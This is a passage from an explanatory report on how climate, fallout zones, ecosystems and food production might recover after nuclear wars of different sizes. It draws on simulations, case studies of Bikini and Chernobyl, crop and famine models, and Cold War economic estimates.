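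In the same 150 Tg simulation, Antarctic sea ice shrank instead, after expanding for about two years. It lost 30% of its volume in a single melting season and then stayed below normal for 15 years, according to *Sudden Reduction of Antarctic Sea Ice Despite Cooling After Nuclear War*, a 2023 study. Shifting winds around the continent drew up warmer water from below, while a strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, sent extra heat south. A large area of open water appeared in the Weddell Sea. After the smaller wars, the ice expanded for about 15 years, so the response seems to change direction somewhere between 47 and 150 Tg.

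This makes it risky to scale up results from small wars, and it means that any "Nuclear Little Ice Age", as Harrison and colleagues call it, would be a northern event. The model cannot show how warmer water would affect Antarctica's ice sheets, because it uses a preset flow of meltwater from the land and does not calculate melting of the floating ice shelves.

### Evidence from the Little Ice Age

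The main historical evidence for long-lasting ice is the Little Ice Age, a cold period that began in the late Middle Ages. Radiocarbon dates show that Arctic ice caps expanded quickly between 1275 and 1300, after several large volcanic eruptions within about 50 years. The haze from each eruption would have cleared within a few years, so something else must have kept the region cold.

A 2012 study by Miller and colleagues, which the National Academies committee describes, simulated how this could have happened. The eruptions made Arctic sea ice grow, and more of it drifted into the North Atlantic and melted. The fresher surface water was less likely to sink, which weakened the overturning circulation and reduced the heat it carried north. In the model, the Atlantic side of the Arctic stayed about 0.75°C colder for nearly a century.

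Harrison and colleagues argue that a large nuclear war would be more likely than a volcanic eruption to cause decades of extra Arctic sea ice. The largest eruption before the Little Ice Age reduced sunlight by about 35 watts per square metre, compared with about 120 in their simulated war, and smoke stays in the atmosphere longer than volcanic haze. Their argument is reasonable and makes such a lasting increase in ice quite believable.

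The medieval cooling is much weaker evidence for changes lasting thousands of years. It followed several eruptions, while a nuclear war would be a single shock. In Miller's simulation, the cold lasted because the overturning circulation weakened, but in Harrison's nuclear war simulation the circulation first became much stronger and then returned to normal. It might weaken later as the extra ice drifts south and melts, but this did not happen in the 30 years simulated. Even in Miller's simulation, the cooling lasted only about a century. The two simulations also used the same family of models, so they are not independent.

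### One ocean model and a warming world

When the National Academies committee wrote its review, researchers had used only the Community Earth System Model to study how a nuclear war would affect the ocean's circulation. Such models are too coarse to simulate eddies, the swirling currents that carry much of the ocean's heat. Instead, they approximate eddies with formulas designed for today's ocean, and nobody has checked whether these formulas work for an ocean several degrees colder.

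Cheung and colleagues have since partly checked these findings with an independently developed Canadian model. In their 20-year simulations, sea ice expanded and the cooling outlasted most of the soot. After a war with 24 Tg of soot, the world stayed about 0.6°C colder through years 6 to 15, then slowly warmed back towards normal. This supports the idea of a long lag, and it looks more like a slow return than a new state. But these wars produced less than a sixth of the soot in the 150 Tg war, so the simulations cannot establish what would happen after the larger one.

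New research on the 150 Tg war still relies on old simulations. For example, the 2026 study of skin cancer by Xu and colleagues used the 2021 run by Bardeen's team, which assumes the climate of 2000. Coupe's and Harrison's teams also kept carbon dioxide at about its level in 2000. Mills and colleagues included rising greenhouse gases, but a technical change that kept their model stable also made it cloudier, which cancelled about nine-tenths of the heat imbalance that drives global warming. In practice, all of these studies measured recovery against a nearly constant climate.

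A remaining cooling of 0.5°C to 1°C is about as much as the world has warmed in the past 20 to 45 years. If greenhouse gases kept rising after the war, they could return the temperature to its pre-war level fairly soon, though the world would still be colder than it would have been without the war. Harrison and colleagues accept that greenhouse warming would offset some of the cooling and limit the spread of ice. They add that a large war would also cut emissions sharply, which would eventually slow the warming or even reverse it. But the carbon dioxide already in the air would not disappear when emissions fell. The ice of the Little Ice Age survived when the air held much less carbon dioxide, which is probably the best reason to doubt that extra Arctic ice would last for thousands of years after a war today.

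The same problem affects the Atlantic circulation. Warming and meltwater are already weakening it, according to the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Global Warming Weakens AMOC While Temporarily Strengthening Nordic Overturning Circulation* (2026), a summary of research published that April. Fresher water sinks less easily, so the surge after a war might be smaller than in a simulation that starts from ocean conditions in 2000. Afterwards, the circulation could settle at its pre-war strength or at the weaker level it would have reached without a war.

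## Fallout zones and wild ecosystems

Recovery on land can mean that radiation has fallen or that the ecosystem has regrown, and people often confuse the two. Radioactive atoms decay at fixed rates, whatever the state of the land, while a forest recovers only if it still has the seeds, roots, soil and animals to regrow from. A place can therefore have recovered by one measure but not by another. On Bikini, a Pacific atoll used for nuclear tests, walking around became fairly safe long before relying on the coconuts for food did. Around Chernobyl, wolves are common in woods that are still radioactive.

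### Seven hours, two days, two weeks

Fallout from a nuclear explosion is a mixture of several hundred kinds of radioactive atoms. Those that decay fastest disappear first and leave the slower ones behind, so the radiation drops steeply at first and then more gradually. A standard approximation for the dose rate, the radiation that a person outdoors would receive per hour, is

R(t) = R₁ · t^(−1.2)

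Here R₁ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion and t is the number of hours since the explosion. Because 7 to the power of 1.2 is about 10, the dose rate falls about tenfold each time t increases sevenfold:

| Time since the explosion | Dose rate (units per hour) |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 7 hours | 100 |
| 49 hours (2 days) | 10 |
| 343 hours (2 weeks) | about 1 |

A shelter is most useful in the first days. Under the rule, someone who stayed outdoors from the first hour would receive about 3,400 units in two weeks and only about 600 more by the end of six months. The rule is accurate to within about 25% for the first two weeks and to within a factor of two for about six months. It assumes that all the fallout comes from explosions at about the same time, so after a later strike upwind, the hours would have to be counted again from the new explosion.

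After a few years, most of the remaining radiation comes from caesium-137 and strontium-90, which have half-lives of about 30 and 29 years. Caesium behaves like potassium and strontium like calcium, so plants take up both from the soil. In people who eat the plants or drink the milk, caesium spreads through the muscles and strontium settles in the bones. Decay alone takes a century to remove 90% of the caesium and two centuries to remove 99%. If a field produced food with eight times the permitted amount of caesium, a farmer relying on decay would have to wait three half-lives, or 90 years.

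Soil can shorten or prolong recovery. Rain washes some caesium below the roots, and clay binds it so tightly that plants absorb little. Peaty soils hold it loosely, which is why some sheep farms in Wales and northern England, more than 2,000 km from Chernobyl, remained under restrictions until 2012, 26 years after the accident.

### Going home to Bikini and Rongelap

The United States exploded 23 nuclear weapons at Bikini between 1946 and 1958, after moving its 167 inhabitants away. In 1968 the government declared the atoll safe, and some families returned in the early 1970s. They had to leave again in 1978 because doctors had found too much caesium in their bodies, most of it from local food. Fallout from the 1954 Castle/Bravo test also reached the people of Rongelap, about 160 km to the east. American officials took them home in 1957, but in 1985 they left on a Greenpeace ship because they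 no longer believed the island was safe.

Coral soil contains little potassium, so coconut palms readily take up caesium instead. In 1998 the International Atomic Energy Agency advised against permanently resettling Bikini under the conditions at the time. It estimated that people living entirely on local food would receive about 15 millisieverts of radiation a year, around six times the world average from natural sources. It also noted that potassium fertiliser would greatly reduce the caesium in the crops.

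The islands are recovering faster than decay alone would allow. In 2003, William Robison and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore estimated that rain washes half the available caesium out of the root zone every 12 years. Loss rates add up, so the combined half-life T is given by

1/T = 1/30 + 1/12

This makes T about 8.5 years, so 90% of the caesium that plants can reach is gone in about 28 years instead of a century. That result applies to sandy islands with heavy rain, and caesium would behave differently in a wheat field on clay.

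By 2002, 44 years after the last nuclear test at Bikini, the number of coral species on its reefs had recovered, but the original community had not. Zoe Richards and colleagues found 183 species that year, compared with 126 recorded before the testing. The increase probably reflects a more thorough search and changes in how biologists classify corals. Of the 126 species recorded earlier, 42 were missing. The researchers attributed 14 of these absences to naming problems or incomplete sampling and considered 28 to be real local losses, including 16 species that live only in lagoons. Larvae drifting from other reefs, including Rongelap's, probably helped restock the atoll.

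### The animals around Chernobyl

The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in 1986 contaminated more than 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine and Belarus. The authorities evacuated the area within 30 km of the reactor, though about a thousand people, most of them elderly, later moved back without permission. Radiation from a bomb's fallout is more intense at first and fades faster than radiation from a reactor's, because a reactor accumulates long-lived material while it runs.

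The highest radiation doses killed several square kilometres of pine forest near the Chernobyl reactor. Elsewhere in the exclusion zone, large animals became common after people left. In 2015 Tatiana Deryabina and colleagues reported from surveys that elk, roe deer, red deer and wild boar were about as numerous in the Belarusian part of the zone as in four uncontaminated nature reserves in the region, and that wolves were more than seven times as numerous. They found no sign that mammals were scarcer where the ground was more radioactive.

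Anders Møller and Timothy Mousseau reached a much bleaker conclusion from studying birds, insects and spiders. In 2007 they reported that the most contaminated forest had less than half as many bird species as sites with normal radiation, and about a third as many birds. They later found fewer bumblebees, butterflies and spiders' webs in contaminated places. Critics argue that they measured radiation in the surroundings instead of the doses the animals received, and did not fully separate the effects of radiation from those of habitat.

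The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Deryabina compared the zone with other nature reserves, while Møller and Mousseau compared hot spots with cleaner places nearby. Birds could be doing badly in the hot spots while the zone as a whole has more wildlife than it did as farmland. Animal counts also can't show whether the animals live shorter lives or whether newcomers are replacing those that die. The evidence for large mammals is fairly strong and suggests that farming, forestry and hunting had limited their numbers more than the radiation does now. The claims about birds and insects are harder to judge without better dose estimates.

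Chernobyl and Bikini can't show how wildlife would recover from a global shock. Chernobyl's original exclusion zone had a radius of 30 km, so a wolf could walk from its edge to its center in a day or two. The surrounding countryside had normal weather, plenty of food and healthy animals that could move in. After a large war, the cold would also affect the places newcomers would come from, and hungry people might hunt the surviving animals.

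In 1985 the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) published an assessment of these wider effects by more than 200 scientists from over 30 countries. Its *Executive Summary* notes that Hiroshima rebuilt with support from an outside world that would hardly exist after a large nuclear war. It concludes that global fallout would probably have little effect on ecosystems compared with other global changes, though local fallout could do great harm. Cold is therefore the greater threat to most land ecosystems. The combined effects of cold and radiation are less clear because nobody had done the necessary experiments, as *Additional Potential Effects of Nuclear War on Ecological Systems* (Hutchinson, Harwell and colleagues, 1985) acknowledged.

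### What a forest needs to grow back

Succession is the sequence in which plant communities replace one another. Primary succession begins on bare rock or fresh sediment, without developed soil, and can take a very long time. Secondary succession, as after a fire or on an abandoned field, is usually faster because the soil is already there. Weeds and grasses arrive first, then shrubs and fast-growing trees, and finally the slow-growing trees of a mature forest. Most land damaged by a nuclear winter would undergo secondary succession unless it also lost its soil.

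Plants can return from surviving roots and stems, from seeds in the soil (the seed bank), or from seeds that arrive from elsewhere. A photograph published by the Office of Technology Assessment shows a chestnut tree in Nagasaki with new leaves and shoots two months after the bomb. Seed banks vary greatly between species. Hutchinson, Cropper and Grover (1985), in *Ecological Principles Relevant to Nuclear War*, note that willow seeds survive only a few days, while those of some legumes last for decades. They also cite Arctic lupins grown from seeds thought to be 10,000 years old, but radiocarbon dating published in 2009 showed that those seeds were modern.

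Many trees of mature forests have no lasting seed bank, so they depend on seedlings and saplings to replace them. A severe frost could kill these young trees along with the adults. Such trees also grow slowly, reproduce late and spread poorly. As a result, trees that tolerate harsh winters are among the most likely to disappear from an area after a severe summer freeze, while weeds that die easily soon come back. Hutchinson and his co-authors admit that this looks like a paradox.

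How much damage cold does to northern trees depends heavily on the time of year. In winter, the buds of many species can survive down to about −40°C. The trees lose this hardiness by summer, and ecologists on the SCOPE project thought that two or more months of continuous summer frost would kill more than 90% of the trees of most species.

A short cold spell is much less dangerous than a long one. The National Academies committee describes a week in the deserts of New Mexico when the temperature fell to −31°C, with no lasting effect on which plants grew there or how abundant they were. It considers duration the important variable, because each failed growing season uses up seeds and stored food that plants can't replace. Nobody knows how many failed seasons it would take to exhaust these reserves.

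### Five cold years in a Tennessee forest

In 1984 Mark Harwell, who later co-edited the SCOPE volume on ecology, published simulations of a forest in the southern Appalachians. The model followed the birth, growth and death of individual trees for 50 years. In each run, temperatures were below normal for the first five years and then returned to normal.

With 3°C of cooling, the forest lost about a quarter of its biomass (the total mass of its living trees) and took three or four decades to catch up with an uncooled forest. With 6°C, it lost about 80%. The loss was greatest a few years after the warmth returned, and at the end of the simulation the forest still had less than half the biomass of the uncooled forest. But the uncooled forest had grown by two-thirds by then, so the cooled forest's biomass could have been up to 83% of its prewar level.

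The types of trees changed too. After 3°C of cooling, only one of the main species, sourwood, disappeared. After 6°C, oak, hickory and tulip poplar were also gone, and red maple, ash and black cherry made up more of the forest. Most of the species that increased their share also grow much farther north. Total biomass might eventually return to normal even if the original mix of species does not.

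These results show how sensitive a forest is to cold, but they don't forecast what a war would do. In the 5 Tg war, land would cool by perhaps 2°C to 2.5°C on average, so the 3°C run is slightly too cold. After a 150 Tg war, summers in the middle of North America would be at least 20°C colder, which is far more cooling than even the 6°C run assumes. The simulations also left out sudden frosts, fires and people cutting wood, all of which would slow recovery.

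Insects could further slow the recovery of vegetation. Hutchinson, Cropper and Grover warn that if insect-eating birds died, insect outbreaks could strip the fast-growing plants that start a succession, because these plants have few chemical defences. The vegetation might then develop erratically until birds and other predators returned.

Soil losses could last longer than either the cold or the insects. A simulation of grassland in Colorado, also done for the SCOPE project, included a severe cold shock. Soil erosion in the first year was 22 to 27 times greater than normal because fewer plants held the ground in place. In the second year, the peak mass of living plants above ground was about 24% lower after a winter war and 32% lower after a summer one. Grass can return within a few seasons if its roots and seeds survive, but a few centimetres of topsoil take centuries to form.

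### Where the cold would help or do most harm

Some dry places might become more productive. The National Academies committee explains that cooling reduces rainfall but also slows the loss of water from soil and leaves. Where water limits growth, plants benefit if this loss falls by more than rainfall does. Measurements at 296 sites on the American Great Plains support the idea, because plants grew more at cooler sites with the same rainfall. But those plants had adapted to their local climates, so the comparison is weak evidence of how plants would respond to a sudden frost in June.

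Tropical rainforest has few long-lived seeds, and most of its plants can't harden themselves against cold. Even temperatures above freezing can damage them. In one experiment on African violets, a tropical house plant, leaves began to suffer irreversible damage within minutes at 1°C, and all died after 12 hours. A freeze is much less likely in the lowland tropics than farther north, but it would do far more harm. The French botanist Auguste Chevalier reported in 1909 that forest regrowing on cleared and burned land in the Ivory Coast had about 30 tree species, compared with 250 to 300 in untouched forest.

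The committee expects plant growth in lakes and rivers to recover from the local effects of fires and ash in 10 to 30 years, based on evidence from volcanic eruptions and wildfires. After Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, the variety of life in the region was almost back to normal within five years, although the eruption had permanently changed some river channels. Fish could take much longer to recover, because a species that dies out in an isolated lake may be unable to return.

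### Where the "centuries" come from

Anspaugh (1986) suggested a much longer recovery time in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, published in an Institute of Medicine volume. He wrote that "it may indeed take centuries before native ecosystems restabilize" if some of the predicted effects of nuclear war happened, though he was sceptical of many of those predictions. The organisers had asked him to speculate, and the figure was his own, not a finding of the Institute.

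He also doubted that any major ecosystem would be completely destroyed. Badly damaged ones would settle down in the end, he thought, but not necessarily into their old form. He had no model that could produce a recovery time. The best available models covered an area about the size of a theatre stage and left out extinction and migration. Instead, Anspaugh presented ratings that experts had agreed at a workshop held by Livermore and Stanford University. These are some of them:

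| Ecosystem | Sensitivity to cold | Recovery from buried seeds | Recovery by resprouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical rainforest | High | Low | Low |
| Savanna | High | Moderate | High |
| Temperate forest | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Grassland | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Northern conifer forest | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tundra | Low | Moderate | Low |

The ratings are useful for comparing ecosystems but can't be converted into years. A mature forest that has lost its trees over a wide area could plausibly take centuries to recover, since its trees may need more than a hundred years to grow old and several generations to spread back. A recovery that long is much less plausible for grassland with its seeds intact. The Academy's 20-year figure for ultraviolet damage doesn't contradict the longer estimate.

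SCOPE gave no number, but thought that some ecosystems would probably never fully return to their earlier state. There is evidence that succession can stall. Hutchinson, Cropper and Grover describe industrial wasteland in northern England where a few vigorous herbs and shrubs had taken over and trees had failed to return. Pollution can help prevent regrowth around smelters, which weakens the comparison with a war. In parts of Sumatra and Venezuela, the climate suits evergreen forest but repeated fires maintain grassland. Something similar could happen after a war if survivors kept burning or grazing the land, even after the weather had returned to normal.

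Research has not advanced much since then. Most studies of ecosystems and climate still concern gradual warming. In 2025 the National Academies committee recommended new models that could handle sudden cold and darkness, much as Anspaugh had in 1986.

### Extinction and the asteroid

A species that disappears from one valley can return only if it survives elsewhere. Species with small ranges, such as a plant that grows on a single mountain or a fish found in one lake, would be most at risk of extinction. People could also cause extinctions in places that the cold had not damaged. The National Academies committee suggests that farmers might abandon fields in the north, which would give some wild species more room, while others cleared tropical forest to replace the lost food. Since far more species live in the tropics, the losses there would probably outweigh the gains in the north.

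The asteroid impact in Mexico 66 million years ago gives an upper bound for a catastrophe of this kind. The asteroid was about 10 km across and released roughly 100 million Mt of energy, ten thousand times as much as the war the Academy studied in 1975. About three-quarters of all species died out, including every dinosaur except the birds.

In 2017 Charles Bardeen and colleagues simulated the aftermath of the asteroid impact with 15,000 Tg of soot, an amount estimated from soot in rocks of that age. Almost no sunlight reached the ground for more than a year, so photosynthesis was impossible. Land cooled by up to 28°C and the ocean by up to 11°C. The 150 Tg war would produce a hundredth as much soot and leave 30% to 40% of normal sunlight in the darkest months, enough for some plants to keep growing. The asteroid also produced large amounts of dust and sulphur, and geologists still disagree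 about how much soot, dust and sulphur each contributed to the extinctions.

Species die out when conditions exceed what they can tolerate, and many could survive a milder shock, so the extinctions can't be divided by a hundred as well. But people have already reduced many species to small, scattered populations. The asteroid is therefore a better upper bound on the darkness and cold after a nuclear war than on the harm that a given amount of either would do today.

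Life recovered from the impact, but with different species. Mammals eventually took over many of the roles that dinosaurs had filled. In 2000 James Kirchner and Anne Weil found that after extinctions in the fossil record, the rate at which new kinds of animals appeared took about 10 million years to reach its peak. That is more than 30 times as long as our species has existed.

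## Food production in the years after the war

Harvests may fail for years after a nuclear war, but the world stores less than a year's food. A society that can't make up the shortfall loses many of the people it needs to rebuild, so its recovery depends on how long the climate takes to recover and how well its people are fed in the meantime.

How long stored food lasts depends on the shortfall as well as the size of the stock. Suppose a country has six months' food in store and its farms produce 60% of what it needs. If S is the stock, measured in months of normal need, and p is output as a share of need, the stock lasts

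T = S / (1 − p)

If a country has six months' food in storage and its farms produce 60% of what it needs, the stored food has to cover the other 40% and lasts 6/0.4, or 15 months. If people eat a tenth less from the start, it has to cover only 30% of normal need and lasts 20 months. If farms produce only 10% of normal need and people eat full rations, it lasts less than seven months. To get through four years at 60% without cutting rations, the country would have to start with more than 19 months' food.

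Researchers estimate the shortfall with a chain of models. A climate model supplies the temperature, sunlight and rain for each square on a map, and a crop model uses them to simulate a plant's growth day by day. A plant needs enough accumulated warmth to ripen, so in a cold year it may still be green when the season ends. In New Zealand's Canterbury region, cooling of 3°C would make wheat ripen about 40 days later, according to *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, and farther south grain might not ripen at all. Researchers then multiply the simulated yields by the area of farmland, convert the harvest into calories, subtract what goes to animals, industry and waste, and calculate how many people the rest can feed.

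### The 5 Tg war, year by year

The most thoroughly tested estimate for the 5 Tg war comes from Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues (2020), in *A regional nuclear conflict would compromise global food security*. They ran six crop models with climate data from two sets of simulations, and combined each post-war year with 29 years of real weather so the result would not depend on one good or bad season. They left out India and Pakistan because they could not estimate the direct damage there.

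Over the first five years, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans averaged 11% below normal. Soybeans fell by 17%, maize by 13%, wheat by 11% and rice by only 3%, because most rice grows in the tropics, where the cooling is milder. Russia lost nearly half its maize, and the United States and Canada lost 17.5% of theirs. Cold harmed maize more than the loss of sunlight did, and the loss of rain harmed it least.

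Production fell furthest in the fourth year, to 12.4% below normal. The paper's abstract describes this as four times the largest drop on record, but the record drop it cites is 4.6%, in 2012, so the ratio is about 2.7. The simulated loss is still far outside modern experience, and losses continue for years. If India and Pakistan produced nothing, the average global loss would be 19%.

The researchers then traced the effect on maize and wheat supplies. In their trade model, a country short of grain first uses its reserves and imports, then cuts its exports and its own consumption.

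| Maize and wheat after the 5 Tg war | Before the war | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves as a share of annual use | 20% | 11% | 0.4% |
| Change in the amount used worldwide | – | −1.2% | −13% |
| People in countries that lose over 10% of their supply | – | 200 million | 3.9 billion |

Food reserves cover most of the shortfall in the first year. By the fourth year, 132 of the 153 countries in the model have used up their reserves, and poor countries that depend on imports do worst. Somalia's wheat supply falls by 92%, while maize and wheat supplies in the United States, Brazil and Argentina fall by less than 3% because these countries can keep the grain they used to export.

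The initial reserves, equal to 2.4 months of use, are an average for 2006 to 2008, when world grain stocks were unusually low. Francesco Laio and colleagues put the world's total food stores at about nine months in 2016. Larger stocks would delay the shortage and might prevent much of it. If countries shared their food, nine months' stores could cover a 12% shortfall for more than six years.

Jägermeyr and colleagues found that harvests recovered gradually after 10 to 15 years. They did not estimate deaths, because hunger also depends on prices, incomes and access to food.

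### Counting the people without food

In 2022 a team led from Rutgers University estimated deaths for six wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the upper air. The team used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model. In the crop model, global production over the first five years fell by 7% after the 5 Tg war, a smaller drop than the average of Jägermeyr's six models, and by up to 50% after the 47 Tg war. After the 150 Tg war, it was about 90% below normal in the third and fourth years.

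The team assumed that people would eat all the stored food in the first year and that international food trade would stop. In its calculations for the second year, it divided each country's food so that as many people as possible got 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to live and work while underweight, and everyone else got nothing.

| Soot (Tg) | Weapons | Killed by the explosions | Without food at the end of year 2 |
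|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These numbers are out of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010. The often-repeated estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people comes from the 37 and 47 Tg scenarios, in which most of the weapons are far more powerful than those in the standard 5 Tg scenario.

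Fish would replace little of the lost food. Wild sea fish supply about 0.5% of the world's calories and 3.5% of its protein. Using fishery simulations, Kim Scherrer and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the catch would fall by up to 29% after a US-Russian war if people fished as they do now. If hungry countries fished harder, the catch could rise by at most about 30% for a year or two and then fall by as much as 70%. Fish would help more if countries managed their fisheries well and let stocks rebuild before a war. The extra catch could then briefly replace roughly 40% of the world's animal protein, though the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate.

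### How much the assumptions matter

In the 5 Tg case, the death toll depends more on the end of trade than on the soot. The Rutgers team calculated that if trade had stopped in 2010 without any war, the world could have fed only 94.8% of its people. That would have left about 350 million without food, more than the 255 million in the table. The number after the war is lower because the team assumed that people would eat half the grain now fed to animals. If food were shared evenly across the world, everyone would have enough after the 5 Tg war, even with normal waste and livestock farming.

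In the smaller wars, eating grain normally fed to animals makes a large difference to the food supply. With livestock farming unchanged, the food available worldwide falls by 8% in the second year after a war that produces 5 Tg of soot. If people eat half the feed grain, it rises to 13.5% above normal. As a partial precedent, farmers in New England sold animals that they could no longer feed in 1816, the "year without a summer" after the eruption of Tambora. If people ate all the feed grain, wasted no food at home and shared food equally between countries, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 Tg of soot.

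After the 150 Tg war, sharing the food equally would leave everyone starving. If people ate half the feed grain, the global loss would fall only from 81% to 77%, because there would be so little grain to divert. An equal share would then be about 500 to 700 kilocalories a day, well below what a body uses at rest. The estimate of 5.3 billion deaths is therefore pessimistic about trade but optimistic about distribution within countries, since it assumes that food goes only to people who will survive. Under the same assumption, pooling the world's food would feed about 1.9 billion people instead of 1.4 billion. Saving most of the others would require new sources of food.

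The team's other omissions make its estimates too pessimistic in some ways and too optimistic in others. The team did not let farmers change crops, move cropland or build greenhouses, and it did not subtract the people killed by the explosions from the number needing food. It also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, sudden killing frosts and the loss of pollinating insects, all of which would reduce harvests.

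According to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture at Stanford, Brian Toon, who worked on both studies, considers deaths from blast, burns and immediate radiation fairly easy to calculate but deaths from environmental change hard to predict. The estimate of 5.3 billion deaths seems best read as the result of assuming one bleak set of responses to the cold. For the larger wars, it also relies on a single crop model. The news service idw reported that Christian Folberth of IIASA, a research institute in Austria, is leading a project to run several models and include disrupted supply chains.

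### When the harvest comes back

In *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes*, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated the decline and recovery of a single crop, maize. The simulation covered 38,572 sites, according to ScienceAlert. Annual production fell by 7% after the 5 Tg war and by 80% after the 150 Tg war, and took 7 to 12 years to recover.

The seven years probably refer to the smallest war. If so, they are shorter than the 10 to 15 years that Jägermeyr and colleagues gave for the same amount of soot. Part of the difference probably comes from how long the soot lasts. Half of Jägermeyr's climate data came from the 2014 simulations by Mills and colleagues, in which soot lasted unusually long. The other half came from newer simulations that let soot clump together, and harvests recovered faster in those.

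Maize production could recover in 12 years after the 150 Tg war, even though the world would still be colder than normal, because a slightly cooler climate does little harm to maize in hot countries and may even help it. ScienceAlert reported that production recovers sooner near the equator and in the southern hemisphere, so the global average could be back to normal while farmers in Canada were still losing crops.

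In the simulations by Shi's team, damage from ultraviolet light peaked six to eight years after the war and cut annual maize production by up to a further 7%, compared with the 80% lost to cold and darkness. Xu and colleagues write that stronger ultraviolet light could also harm the skin and eyes of livestock while farmers are trying to rebuild their herds.

Farmers could recover some of the loss by sowing faster-ripening maize in the coldest years and returning to slower varieties as the weather warmed. In the simulation, this raised production over the recovery period by 10% compared with keeping the same varieties. If the harvest were a fifth of normal, a 10% increase would bring it only to 22% of normal.

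The right seed might also be hard to find. Most commercial maize is hybrid, and its saved seed doesn't breed true, so farmers buy new seed every year. Shi and colleagues propose that governments prepare "Agricultural Resilience Kits" of seed and equipment for each region. Traditional varieties may not solve the problem either, because farmers have bred them for local conditions. *Maladaptation in cereal crop landraces following a soot-producing climate catastrophe* examines how poorly such varieties of barley, maize, rice and sorghum would match their home climate after a war. A suitable variety might exist in another country.

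Food per survivor, like output per survivor, could recover well before total food production does. If 5.3 billion people starved by the end of the second year, the 1.4 billion left would need only about a fifth as much food as the prewar world, so they could eat normally even while harvests were far below prewar levels.

### Growing food under a dark sky

David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in their 2014 book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* that people could produce enough food even if the sun were blocked for years. Denkenberger helped found the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which has done much of the research since. ALLFED's main proposals are to grow cold-tolerant crops such as wheat and potatoes in the tropics, build simple greenhouses, farm seaweed, turn wood into sugar in converted paper mills, and make protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or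 hydrogen.

Seaweed looks promising because it grows quickly and the tropical ocean would stay fairly warm. In 2024 Florian Jehn of ALLFED and colleagues calculated that, after a 150 Tg war, seaweed farms could expand within 9 to 14 months to supply the equivalent of 45% of human food demand. People could not safely eat that much seaweed because it contains a lot of iodine, so much of it would have to replace crops used for animal feed and fuel. Another ALLFED group, led by Morgan Rivers, concluded that with continued trade and rapid adaptation, the world could prevent many and perhaps all of the famine deaths.

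*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results from the first direct test of crops in these conditions. The researchers grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers that reproduced the light and temperature of an extreme nuclear winter. Under tropical conditions, at 18°C to 20°C, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of today's world average. Canola and potatoes seemed to do better, though the researchers had only one pot of each.

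In the chamber with the weaker light of a temperate region, the wheat stems collapsed under their own weight. The researchers gathered up to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would recover much less from a flattened field. Wheat in a brighter chamber stayed upright, so the dim light probably caused the collapse. Existing crop models don't include this kind of failure, so they may overestimate cereal harvests in the north. A few pots are weak evidence for a continent's yield, but the experiment supports moving crops towards the equator and weakens the case for continuing to grow them in Europe or North America. ALLFED deserves credit for publishing the failure, since it has an interest in showing that food can be grown.

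### Trade, fuel and governments

Critics of the optimistic case can accept this biology and still doubt that enough industry would survive to produce these foods. A seaweed farm needs rope, boats and fuel, and a gas-fed protein factory needs steel, electricity and skilled workers. After a US-Russian war, many of the countries that make such equipment would be in ruins. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which designs balanced diets from these foods for the 150 Tg war, lists the state of industry, energy and trade among its major uncertainties.

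How quickly a new food source can be built matters as much as the equipment for it. In the example with six months' food in store and farms producing at 60%, a source that takes 15 months to build is ready just as the stores run out. With farms at 10%, it is ready more than eight months too late. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) treats building new sources before the stores run out as the central problem for a United States that can grow nothing outdoors and import nothing, a deliberately extreme case that it considers unlikely even in a nuclear winter.

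In a network model by Jehn and colleagues (2025), most countries lose 50% to 100% of their imports of wheat, maize, soybeans and rice after a war that produces 37 Tg of soot, mainly because the cold harms crops most in the big exporting countries. Governments might reduce trade further by restricting exports. Several countries restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008 although the world harvest was good, and the price roughly tripled within months. In one economic model of the 5 Tg war, food availability falls by only a few per cent if trade continues, but by several times as much if it breaks down.

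The Rutgers team's assumption that trade would stop completely still seems too pessimistic for most wars. A country with spare grain would badly want fuel, medicines and spare parts, and high prices would encourage farmers everywhere to plant more. Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026), in *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, found that such incentives would make the effect on consumption smaller than earlier studies estimated. Yet in several of their scenarios cereal prices rose more than tenfold. A family that already spends half its income on food could not pay that, so people could starve even where markets still worked, unless governments bought food for them or rationed it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited war could overwhelm governments when people most needed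 their help.

Hinge and colleagues also found that wrong forecasts of harvest losses considerably worsen the damage, and that too much optimism does more harm than too much pessimism. A government that expected normal harvests in three years, when they were ten years away, would probably release its grain too soon and have little left for the worst years.

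## Cold War estimates of economic recovery

In the 1950s and 1960s, American planners did not expect a nuclear war to ruin harvests for years. They asked how soon an attacked economy would regain its old output, and mostly looked for the answer in the number of people and factories that would survive. The best-known estimate came from Herman Kahn, a physicist turned strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) contains a table that matches American deaths with the time the economy would need to recuperate:

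| Deaths | Years of recuperation |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

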